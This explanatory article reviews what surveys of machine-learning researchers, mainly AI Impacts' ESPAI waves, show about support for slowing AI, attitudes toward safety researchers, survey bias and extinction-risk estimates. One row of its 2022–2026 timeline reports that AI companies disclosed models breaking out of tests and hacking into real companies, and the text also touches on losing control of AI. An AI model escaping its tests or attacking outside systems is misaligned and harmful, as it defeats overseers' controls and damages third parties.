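# What machine-learning researchers say about slowing AI and about colleagues who focus on its risks: the survey evidence

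## The claim that calls for a ban cost safety researchers their standing

Machine-learning researchers develop the methods behind modern artificial intelligence (AI). A minority of them work on AI safety, which means keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. Several groups have surveyed machine-learning researchers about these dangers. The main source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research organisation AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

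During those years, campaigners and some scientists began calling for the development of more capable AI to be paused, halted or banned. This prohibition advocacy, which is distinct from calls for more safety research or ordinary regulation, has continued ever since. Some people who share the campaigners' worries fear that it has made machine-learning researchers less receptive to concerns about risk, or lowered the standing of safety researchers among their colleagues. The term "backlash claim" refers to this fear.

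### Two claims in one

The backlash claim has two parts. The first is that calls for a ban change researchers' opinions, so that they take the risk less seriously or want faster progress than they otherwise would. The second is that these calls lower safety researchers' standing, meaning how far colleagues respect them and are willing to hire, fund, cite or work with them.

Either part of the claim could be true without the other. A researcher who reads the arguments for a pause may come to take extinction more seriously, yet think less of risk-focused colleagues because she finds the people who want to close her laboratory ridiculous. Another may decide that the alarm is hype but keep hiring people to test models for dangerous behaviour because he needs that work done. Measuring both effects would therefore require separate survey questions about the probability of catastrophe and respect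 for colleagues.

The claim about standing also assumes that irritation with campaigners spreads to safety researchers who don't campaign, so that someone who never signed a letter loses a job offer or a co-author. Campaigners and safety researchers overlap, but many safety researchers have never campaigned for anything.

### Arguments for and against

This worry predates the campaigns for a ban. In an August 2022 essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander compared AI to a world where oil companies and environmental activists form one "fossil fuel community" and all go to the same parties. He said that little separated the people who build stronger AI systems from the people who worry about them. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts summarised his lesson as being that agitating for slower progress means "defecting"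 against friends, and that those friendships help to ensure that AI laboratories take safety seriously.

Grace also quoted the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who explicitly predicted a loss of standing. Byrnes expected attempts to slow research through regulation to fail, because voters, politicians and businesses all like new technology. He also thought such attempts would lead AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". He made this forecast before any large campaign existed and offered no data for it.

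Grace disagreed. She argued that most AI researchers do not want to destroy the world and that many agree the risk is serious, so pushing for caution is a way of cooperating with them. As evidence, she cited surveys in which the median researcher gave a 5–10% chance of human extinction. But that figure measures only how likely researchers think extinction is, and a researcher who puts it at 10% can still resent a stranger who wants to stop his project.

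Grace also asked who "we" are. If a campaign by safety researchers would look like a betrayal, people outside their circle could run it instead. But this helps only if machine-learning researchers can tell the two groups apart, and Byrnes's forecast assumes they won't bother to. Grace accepted that the people in control of AI development could respond badly. She objected mainly to the word "defection", because it puts the moral blame on the cautious side, and she thought "We might get punished" was the honest way to put it. She added that talk of betrayal could create the hostility it predicts, since developers who hear it will conclude that safety people see themselves as traitors.

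Grace relied on her own experience to judge whether people can be persuaded. Friends had moved toward her views around the time she argued for them in conversation, and she guessed that the sceptics who won't change their minds are concentrated on Twitter, close to the people who talk most about AI risk. One person's acquaintances are weak evidence, but Byrnes had no more evidence than she did.

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that a government-imposed pause would do harm, an argument easily confused with the claim that calling for a pause causes a backlash. She expected a pause to hurt research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their operators intend), because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. She also expected some development to move underground or to countries with looser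 rules. Finally, she expected chips to keep improving while training stood still, with price-performance doubling every 2.5 years and so rising at least sixteenfold in a decade. Developers could use all of that improvement at once when the pause lifted, causing a sudden jump in capabilities.

Belrose opposed a pause on safety grounds, so opposing a pause is not by itself evidence of contempt for safety work. Scepticism about the risk is not by itself evidence of a backlash against campaigners either, because sceptics could hold the same views if nobody had ever proposed a ban. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) includes Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, among those who think the fear of an AI takeover is overblown; he sees capture and centralised control of AI as the greater danger. Other sceptics there argue that doomsday talk distracts from present harms and could lead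 to rules that favour the largest companies.

Demands have become more concrete since 2022. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that wants a halt. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used to train a model) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, an existing model, took about four times the upper limit. The treaty would also outlaw some research on algorithms and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Byrnes was talking about regulation in general, whereas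 this treaty would make part of many conference authors' ordinary work illegal. If any proposal could turn them against its supporters, this one could, but a plausible motive for resentment does not establish that they feel it.

More recently, people who all take the danger seriously have argued over this claim. One critic of MIRI reported often meeting readers who had been put off the subject by the institute and then won back by a milder writer. A sceptic replied that most of the people AI executives need to convince have never heard of MIRI and simply find the danger implausible. Both accounts are impressions, and they concern general readers at least as much as machine-learning researchers.

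*What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that fear of publicly criticising powerful people kept alignment researchers from calling out bad reasoning inside the AI companies. The researcher recalls downvoting a critical post for fear that the community would alienate OpenAI. On this account, part of the goodwill that safety researchers enjoyed before 2023 was a reward for keeping quiet. A later loss of standing would then be real, but it would not show that speaking up was a mistake.

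An opposing claim is that radical demands help moderates. Students of social movements use the term "radical flank effect" for a change in support for a movement's moderates caused by the demands or tactics of its radicals. *Explaining the Joke*, an essay in favour of pausing, repeats the campaigner Holly Elmore's argument that fringe groups help moderates by shifting the range of ideas people regard as acceptable, without damaging the moderates' credibility. In the comments under *Pausing AI might be good policy but it's bad politics*, one reader offered Extinction Rebellion as a precedent. The British climate protesters demanded net-zero emissions by 2025, and the milder target of 2050 entered the mainstream. Another reader was unconvinced. The sequence of events doesn't show that the protests caused the change, and the 2050 target had other supporters.

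The two sides may not disagree, because they tend to have different audiences in mind. Elmore's case rests on a receptive public, while Byrnes was thinking of AI researchers, whose work a ban would stop. A campaign could make safety research look moderate to a legislator and, at the same time, suspect to an AI researcher. Experiments on radical flanks have mostly tested the general public, so they can settle only part of the question.

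### Advocacy and its rivals, 2022 to 2026

Blaming or crediting advocacy for a change in researchers' views requires accounting for what else happened at the same time.

| Date | Calls and warnings | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | An open letter asks laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
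| May 2023 | Scientists and executives sign a statement on extinction risk, without asking for a ban | |
| October–November 2023 | | US executive order on AI; first international AI safety summit, in Britain |
| August 2024 | | The European Union's AI Act enters into force |
| September 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | |
| October 2025 | A public statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence | |
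| Summer 2026 | | AI companies disclose that their models broke out of tests and hacked into real companies |
| September 2026 | Researchers and executives at AI companies issue public warnings | |

The entries in the middle column call for different things. The signatories of the May 2023 statement asked only that the risk of extinction from AI be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so their statement does not count as advocating a ban, even if many researchers saw it as part of the same wave of alarm. The 2025 statement, which tens of thousands of people signed, called for prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable.

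In September 2026 some AI researchers issued warnings like those of campaigners. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of its race. A day later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a long-established safety researcher, who now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on AI firms to slow down (*AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future*, Daily Sabah, 2026). By the end of the month Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic had urged governments in a paper to act, because automating AI research could set off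 an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in AI's abilities (*The window for action may close*, Stan, 2026). Asking firms to slow down is less than asking for a ban, but these speakers carry more weight in the profession than an outside protest group does.

Researchers can also influence the campaigns. When Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, she was responding to researchers' warnings, and asked how many more of the companies' own engineers and scientists would need to sound the alarm (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). If researchers' worry leads to more campaigning, the two will rise together even if the campaigns neither persuade nor repel any researchers.

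It is just as hard to separate the causes of changes in researchers' views in 2023. GPT-4 and the pause letter appeared in the same month that spring, and a researcher whose views shifted that year may have been reacting to the model, the letter, the new political attention or all three.

### How a survey can and cannot register a change of mind

ESPAI is a repeated cross-sectional survey, in which a new sample answers the same questions in each wave. It can detect changes in the group's overall opinion but not in individual members' opinions. If 30% of authors want slower progress in two successive waves, perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps a tenth of all authors stopped wanting slower progress while another tenth started wanting it.

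A panel survey questions the same people more than once. A research team that asked the same 500 authors in 2022 and 2024 could count how many changed their answer and in which direction. It could also ask those who changed what they had read or heard in between, which would come much closer to testing the backlash claim.

Both designs suffer from participation bias, which arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. If researchers who had grown tired of the campaigners deleted every invitation to a survey on AI risk, the remaining respondents would be more worried on average, and a real backlash would look like growing concern about AI risk.

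A framing effect is a change in survey answers caused by the wording of the question. More people may agree to "taking time to test new systems" than to "slowing down AI", even if both phrases describe the same policy. Two surveys that worded the question differently therefore cannot show a trend, even if their respondents are similar.

A single poll cannot show a change either. The online publication Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* on the Romanian site Playtech. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. That figure may come from the same poll, with two answers added together. Cybernews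 ran its poll within weeks of the September warnings, and there was no earlier round to compare it with. Even if the 103 were a random sample, the margin of error on a 40% share would be more than nine percentage points either way.

Advocates also use these surveys. Grace, who ran the 2022 wave of ESPAI, based part of her case for slowing AI on researchers' answers, and did so again for a wider readership in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023). In their draft treaty, Aaron Scher and colleagues cite the 2023 wave, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI able to outperform humans at all tasks. Scher told TVW in a 2026 television appearance that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance" that the technology kills everyone. The two claims don't quite match, because if only 38%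 answered 10% or more, the median answer to that question was below 10%, and "extremely bad" covers more than everyone's death. He may have meant another of the survey's questions, since ESPAI asks about catastrophe in several wordings and the medians differ. Researchers invited to the next survey can know that campaigners will quote the results, and knowing this may affect who replies.

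## How the large surveys of conference authors are made and who answers them

Most machine-learning research appears at conferences, so AI Impacts draws up its invitation list from conference papers. For the 2023 wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They searched these papers and other sources for email addresses and found 20,066. Seniority did not matter, so doctoral students with one paper were invited along with heads of laboratories, but engineers who never publish were left out.

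### The invitation and the payment

The team kept the invitation vague to limit participation bias. In the 2023 email, they described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) read on the opening page only that this was a study of progress in AI, that their answers would stay anonymous and that they should give their best guesses.

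The 2023 emails only thinly disguised the fact that the survey would ask about catastrophe. They included links to earlier ESPAI results and the names of some of the researchers, with their affiliations to AI Impacts and the universities of Oxford and Bonn. Anyone who followed a link or remembered the headlines about an earlier wave could have expected those questions.

Paying respondents also helps to avoid a sample of enthusiasts, because money attracts people who have no strong feelings about AI's future. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), before the main mailing in October 2023 the team drew two random groups of 1,003 addresses and offered $50 to one group and nothing to the other. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the group first offered nothing. Depending on their country,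 respondents could choose a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes, so the fee worked out at nearly $190 an hour. The team invited the main group on 15 October, sent reminders on four separate days, and closed the survey on 24 October.

### Why some questions have only a few hundred answers

AI Impacts had far more questions than a respondent could answer in 15 minutes, so it showed most of them to only a random 5% to 50% of respondents. Several questions concern high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), AI Impacts' term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

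| Question in the 2023 wave | Answers analysed |
|---|---|
| How good or bad HLMI will be for humanity in the long run | 2,704 |
| When HLMI will be feasible | 1,714 |
| How much society should prioritise AI safety research | 1,329 |
| How likely AI is to cause extinction or similar disempowerment (three wordings) | 1,321, 661 and 655 |
| When all occupations will be fully automatable | 774 |
| What pace of progress would make the respondent most optimistic | 675 |
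| How far people's concerns about AI are due to misunderstandings | 671 |

The numbers are low because each person saw a random selection of the questions, not because people refused to answer. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped question. The 675 people who answered the pace question are therefore a random draw from everyone who took the survey. They share any bias in the full group, but their smaller number does not add any bias.

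With 675 answers, chance alone can move a result near 50% by almost four percentage points either way. The 2022 wave was much smaller. That year, 263 people answered the question on safety research, for a margin of about six points, and 149 answered one of the extinction questions, for a margin of about eight. A shift of a few points between 2022 and 2023 could therefore be due to chance.

Splitting the questions also makes it hard to see how one person's opinions are related. For the backlash claim, it would be useful to know whether the researchers who want faster progress also think that worried people misunderstand AI. But only about 160 people answered both questions if the survey software drew respondents for each independently.

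### The four waves

| Wave | Answers collected | Authors invited | Number invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML, papers from 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors, papers from 2021 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | October | Six venues, papers from 2022 | 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | 15% |
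| 2024 | December | Six venues, papers from 2023 | 19,874 | 2,052, of whom 1,580 analysed | 10% |

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the 2016 numbers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). The number invited in 2022 is calculated from the 738 responses and the 17% response rate. The team wrote to only half of the eligible authors that year because it split the addresses with another group running its own survey.

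The move from two venues to six in 2023 could have changed the results by bringing in a different kind of researcher. Grace and colleagues compared the full sample with the respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, about 58% of the total, and found that their opinions closely matched.

The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. AI Impacts had 2,052 respondents but removed nearly a quarter of them because it had invited them by mistake, which left the 1,580 in the title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents, so by that measure the latest wave was not the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, as AI Impacts describes it.

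The response rate may have fallen less than the drop from 15% to 10% suggests. In 2023 the team counted only working addresses. If the 19,874 addresses for 2024 include dead ones, the comparable rate for 2023 is 14%, and the rate fell by about a quarter. Tired or irritated researchers could have caused the fall, as could an invitation list with many people who should not have been on it.

### Comparing people who answered with people who did not

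About 15,700 people with working addresses did not take part in 2023. To compare them with those who did, Grace and colleagues randomly sampled 369 responders and 589 non-responders. They looked up public information on each person's gender, region, citations, the year they started a doctorate, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

Industry researchers were 61% as common among responders as among non-responders. If 30% of the non-responders worked in industry, about 18% of the responders did. People in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and authors with 1,000 or more citations responded at 69% of it. Women were 66% as common among responders as among non-responders, though they made up only about one in ten of either group.

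Gaps like these distort a result only if the missing people would have answered differently, and the survey provides some evidence on that. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave a 5% or higher chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, against 58% of all respondents, so including the missing senior authors would hardly change the figure. Respondents in industry and academia also gave the same median probability of extinction. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave a higher median than those who took it in Europe or North America, which suggests that a balanced sample would have shown slightly more concern.

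This comparison cannot reveal differences of opinion between people with the same public profile. If two assistant professors work in the same city and have the same number of citations, but one finds talk of AI risk absurd and deletes the email while the other answers it, the comparison would show no difference between them. Any correction based on it would use the second professor's answers to represent the first's views. This is a serious limit when testing the backlash claim, because a public profile does not show whether someone is fed up with campaigners.

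Paul Christiano illustrated how large the problem could be in a comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Grace's summary of the results. Roughly 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Christiano supposed that researchers with this level of worry were three times as likely to answer as the rest. Only about 18% of all the invited authors would then be that worried. A third of them and a ninth of the others would have replied, which gives both the 15% response rate and the 40% share. Nobody has shown that the gap is anywhere near that large, but the demographic comparison does not rule it out.

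Another commenter proposed inviting about 4,000 people at random and paying them more, perhaps $100 each, to raise the response rate. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, published in October 2025, Grace says her team could still try something similar, by paying some people much more than $50 and estimating what difference it makes. If the people who responded only because of the larger fee gave the same answers as everyone else, that would be much better evidence than a comparison of citation counts.

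### Objections to the survey, and the replies

Some critics say that a 15% response rate is too low to represent a profession. AI Impacts replies that this rate is normal or better for a survey of its kind. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but larger mailings had lower rates, and a survey sent to more than 20,000 people could expect around 10%. Response rates in other surveys of researchers vary widely. Baobao Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019 and got answers from 524, or 20%, although AI Impacts notes that they reworded many of its questions. A 2022 survey of people who publish on computational linguistics had 327 respondents from a target population of 6,323, about 5%. A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had more respondents than ESPAI's 2023 wave but a response rate of only 4%.

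So ESPAI compares well with its peers, but all these surveys are missing most of the people they tried to reach.

#### Do worried people answer more often?

AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers are probably more eager to take part, and a handful of people wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. But it argues that safety researchers are too few to matter, because only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

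That figure is less reassuring when the next option down, "a lot", is included. That option was for people who had thought enough to have their own views on the topic, and the two options together account for 1,113 people, or about 40% of the sample. AI Impacts' stronger argument is that people who had thought about the subject only a little or very little gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole group, so enthusiasts cannot have produced that median by themselves.

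In its FAQ, though, AI Impacts makes this argument for only one number, and not for the questions on pace, safety research or misunderstanding, where people interested in the topic might skew the results more.

It is also unclear how closely interest and worry are related, because two tables in Grace and colleagues' appendix conflict. In one, 71% of people who had thought a lot or a great deal gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little. In the other, people who had thought more and people who had thought less have the same median, 5%, which is impossible if both tables define the groups in the same way. The 71% is probably wrong, because it would mean that the first table's two groups contained nearly all the respondents who gave 10% or more, leaving almost none among the hundreds who had thought a moderate amount.

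*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises a different possibility, that surveys like this may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both biases could be present, since a person can expect rapid progress and be frightened by it.

#### Do sceptics stay away?

In 2024 the team added a link that let people say why they were declining, but only 12 used it. Two of them said that, among other motives, they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from research of this kind, such as advocacy for slowing AI progress, or attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". This is close to what the backlash claim predicts, that dislike of advocacy keeps researchers out of a survey about risk, but it comes from only two people among nearly 20,000.

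From this tiny poll, AI Impacts estimates that such motives might explain about 10% of non-responses. It doubts the share is that high and says the effect would be small even if it were. The arithmetic supports this. Ten per cent of the non-responders in 2023 would be 8.5% of everyone invited. Suppose all of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and the other non-responders resembled the people who answered. The median for all invited authors would still be 5%, because only 42% of respondents gave a lower figure. An opinion held by 40% of respondents would be held by about 37% of all invited authors if none of that 8.5% shared it. An error of three points is modest for a single wave, but it is as large as some of the changes between waves.

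Sceptics could also open the survey, dislike the questions and leave. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened it answered nothing. They could see three pages before they had to answer a question to continue, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts reasons that if mentions of extinction had put many people off, more would have quit when they reached them.

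The same defence is weaker for 2022, when only 73% of the 738 respondents finished the survey. If most of those who gave up were sceptics, the answers to the later questions in that wave overstate how worried researchers were.

#### Who pays for it and who runs it

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two grant-makers that also fund work on risks from advanced AI, paid for Grace and colleagues' research. An opinion piece in Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, discusses the survey in the context of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Critics of the movement say its speculation about the future distracts from harms AI already causes, including discrimination and threats to privacy and labour rights.

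AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please its funders, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. Much of the money also goes to respondents, and Grace thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

This addresses the suspicion that the team skews its results for money. The more plausible worry is that people who already take extinction seriously choose the questions and which answers to emphasise. AI Impacts has some protection against this too. Half the 2023 respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. The team also registered its analysis plan in advance and released the anonymised answers, so critics can analyse them and decide for themselves which results to emphasise.

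In December 2024 Ben Weinstein-Raun, one of the survey's authors, revisited the 2023 data in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which AI Impacts published with new charts and open-source code. Outsiders can use the code to check for mistakes in how the team turned raw answers into published figures, but no reanalysis can show what the people who never replied thought.

The names on the invitation could also affect who answers. In 2022 Grace tried sending it with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and MIRI, the institute that now campaigns for a halt. All drew response rates of 8–9% before reminders. She warns that this was not a careful experiment, since she was also changing other parts of the email. Equal response rates would also not prove that a logo makes no difference, because MIRI's name might attract some worried researchers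 and put off an equal number of sceptics, which would make the sample more worried without changing the rate.

#### How much the wording matters

The wording of questions about timing greatly affects the answers. Half of the respondents received a probability, such as 50%, and estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half received a number of years and estimated the probability of HLMI by then. In 2023, the first version produced an estimate of 17 years until a 50% chance of HLMI, and the second produced an estimate of 34 years.

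Asking about jobs instead of tasks changes the answers even more. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. Portfolio reports that there was still a 56-year gap in the 2024 wave. It is hard to see how machines that could do every task would need decades more to do every job, so at least some of these answers are not settled beliefs.

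AI Impacts counts this inconsistency among the survey's real weaknesses. Its remedy is to ask several versions of a question and report the differences.

Critics have also asked whether people who write "5%" mean something much smaller. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave estimates of AI's existential risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. AI Impacts answers that, as far as it knows, researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone with a tiny number in mind would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

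That problem does not affect the questions about attitudes, which offer a short list of verbal answers. In 2023 the team also tested the wording of one of these, the safety-priority question, by showing half of the people answering it an extra example of safety research, on reducing bias in AI models. Their answers barely differed from the other half's. Grace and colleagues report only one wording each for the pace and misunderstanding questions, so nobody knows how much a different wording would change those results.

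#### The missing staff of frontier companies

ESPAI probably includes too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports that the survey team acknowledges this for the 2024 wave and attributes it to those companies publishing less and less at the venues where the team finds names. Industry researchers who were invited were also less likely to respond, at least in 2023. ESPAI is therefore mainly a survey of academics, while many of the people whose projects would be halted by a ban work at companies and may never be invited.

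## What authors say about catastrophic risk

AI Impacts has asked researchers four questions about how likely an AI catastrophe is. People who quote the results sometimes treat the four as one, although they produce different numbers and the answers have not changed in the same way over time.

### The wording of the questions

AI Impacts has asked about the long-run impact of HLMI since 2016. In the wording that Grace and colleagues print, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and are asked "How positive or negative do you expect the overall impact of this to be" for humanity in the long run. They divide 100% among five outcomes: extremely good (for example, "rapid growth in human flourishing"), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, "human extinction").

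The later waves also included direct questions about extinction, two in 2022 and three in 2023. Each was about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed only in the cause and the time limit, and each respondent in 2023 saw just one.

| Question | Cause named | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None |
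| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None |
| 100-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" |

Disempowerment presumably means that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. A respondent who expects people to live comfortably under machine rule could therefore give the same answer as one who expects everyone to die. Aaron Scher left out this distinction in his television claim about AI killing everyone.

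In 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome on the impact question was 9%, while the means on the three extinction questions ranged from 14% to 19%, even though the same people answered both kinds of question. The impact question ought to produce the highest figures, because it assumes that HLMI arrives, which the extinction questions do not, and "extremely bad" could include disasters short of extinction. The format is a likely reason for the lower figure. Someone who wants to put 50% on an extremely bad outcome has to take those points away from four other outcomes, two of them good, whereas the extinction questions include no good outcomes.

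The loss-of-control question has a similar problem. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, since people could also deliberately use it to kill. The estimates should therefore be no higher than for the general question. But respondents gave a mean of 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for AI advances in general. AI Impacts assigned people to the questions at random, and a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Naming a specific mechanism probably makes the catastrophe easier to imagine.

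According to the opinion piece in Scientific American, questions framed around extinction exaggerate the danger. The difference between 9% and 16% suggests that framing affects the answers. But framing does not explain most of the concern, because 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance on the impact question, which mentions extinction only as an example in one of its five options.

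### The answers by wave

On the impact question, the median for an extremely bad outcome has stayed the same while other measures have fallen.

| Impact of HLMI | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | – | 559 | 2,704 |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean for "extremely bad" | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Median for "extremely good" | 20% | 10% | 10% |

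The ten-point drop in the share giving at least 10% is too large to be sampling error. Grace and colleagues found that the mean for extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, so respondents moved away from both ends of the scale rather than simply becoming more optimistic. These figures don't show why. Zhang and colleagues found a median of only 2% in 2019, but AI Impacts notes that they changed the definition of HLMI, so their result does not belong in this series.

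Answers to the extinction questions did not fall by a comparable amount. The 2022 and 2023 figures below come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 figures from press reports.

| Question | Wave | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| General | 2024 | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
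| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| All three combined | 2024 | 1,489 | – | 18.2% | 51% |

So few people answered in 2022 that chance could have moved the mean on the general question by more than three points either way. A five-point fall, like the one on the impact question, would probably still have been visible.

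Portfolio reports the 2024 results in the most detail. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article from SMARTmania, also gives a median of 10% and rounds the mean to 18%. Neither article gives a 2024 figure for the impact question, so that series ends in 2023.

On the general extinction question, the mean rose from 15.7% in 2022 to 16.2% in 2023 and 18.3% in 2024. Combining the 2022 and 2023 means from the impact question with the 2024 mean from the extinction question would wrongly suggest a fall from 14% to 9%, then a doubling to 18%. The figures for the most worried respondents also come from different questions. Grace and colleagues report that one in ten respondents to the 2023 impact question gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. Portfolio reports that 26% of respondents to the 2024 extinction questions gave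 extinction or disempowerment at least that chance. These figures do not show that the most worried group more than doubled.

Combining the 2023 answers to the three extinction questions, as AI Impacts did for 2024, allows a fairer comparison. The combined 2023 mean is about 16.6%, and between 46% and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. If AI Impacts split respondents among the questions in similar proportions in both years, the mean rose by less than two percentage points and the share giving at least 10% rose by between four and five. The rise in the share is larger than chance would usually produce, but the response rate was lower in 2024, so a different mix of respondents could explain it.

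### How the median doubled while the mean barely moved

The median can rise from 5% to 10% in a year even if few researchers change their estimates. Suppose eleven researchers put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 75%. The median is 5%, but it would be 10% if one of the researchers who answered 5% had answered 10% instead.

The median is the sixth answer, 5%. The mean is the total, 178, divided by eleven, or about 16%. Both are close to the real results for the general question in 2023. The mean is higher because the two most worried researchers contribute 125 of the 178 points. The median would be 5% whether they answered 75% or 11%, since both answers are above it.

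If one of the researchers who answered 5% had answered 10%, the median would double to 10% and the mean would rise by less than half a percentage point. If instead the researcher who answered 75% had answered 20%, the mean would drop to about 11% and the median would stay at 5%.

Both things happened in the real surveys. In 2023, 47% of respondents to the general question gave a probability of at least 10%. Hardly anyone chose a number between 5% and 10%, so the median would have reached 10% if another three in every hundred had answered that high. On the impact question, the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median did not reflect the change because the share was below half in both years. Shares and means are therefore better than medians for detecting a shift in opinion, and a doubled median may reflect only a small one.

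Press coverage has confused the median with the mean. IFLScience described 5% as the "mean prediction" in the 2023 survey, when the mean was more than three times as high. It also quoted the researchers' own statement that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a chance "greater than" 10%. The label on Grace and colleagues' chart of these results reads "10% or higher", which must be correct, because the median on the loss-of-control question was exactly 10%. That would be impossible if 51% of respondents had given a higher figure. The difference in wording matters because many respondents answered exactly 10%.

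### Disagreement and mixed feelings

Researchers disagree too much for a single number to describe what they think. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the public answers to the general question from 2023. The answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and still ranged from 0% to 70% after excluding the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

Kauk also asked 241 language models the same question and got mostly similar answers. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The experts' answers varied five times as much. He suspects that the models' answers reflect what people have written, including published polls. If so, anyone who asks a chatbot what experts believe may wrongly conclude that they agree.

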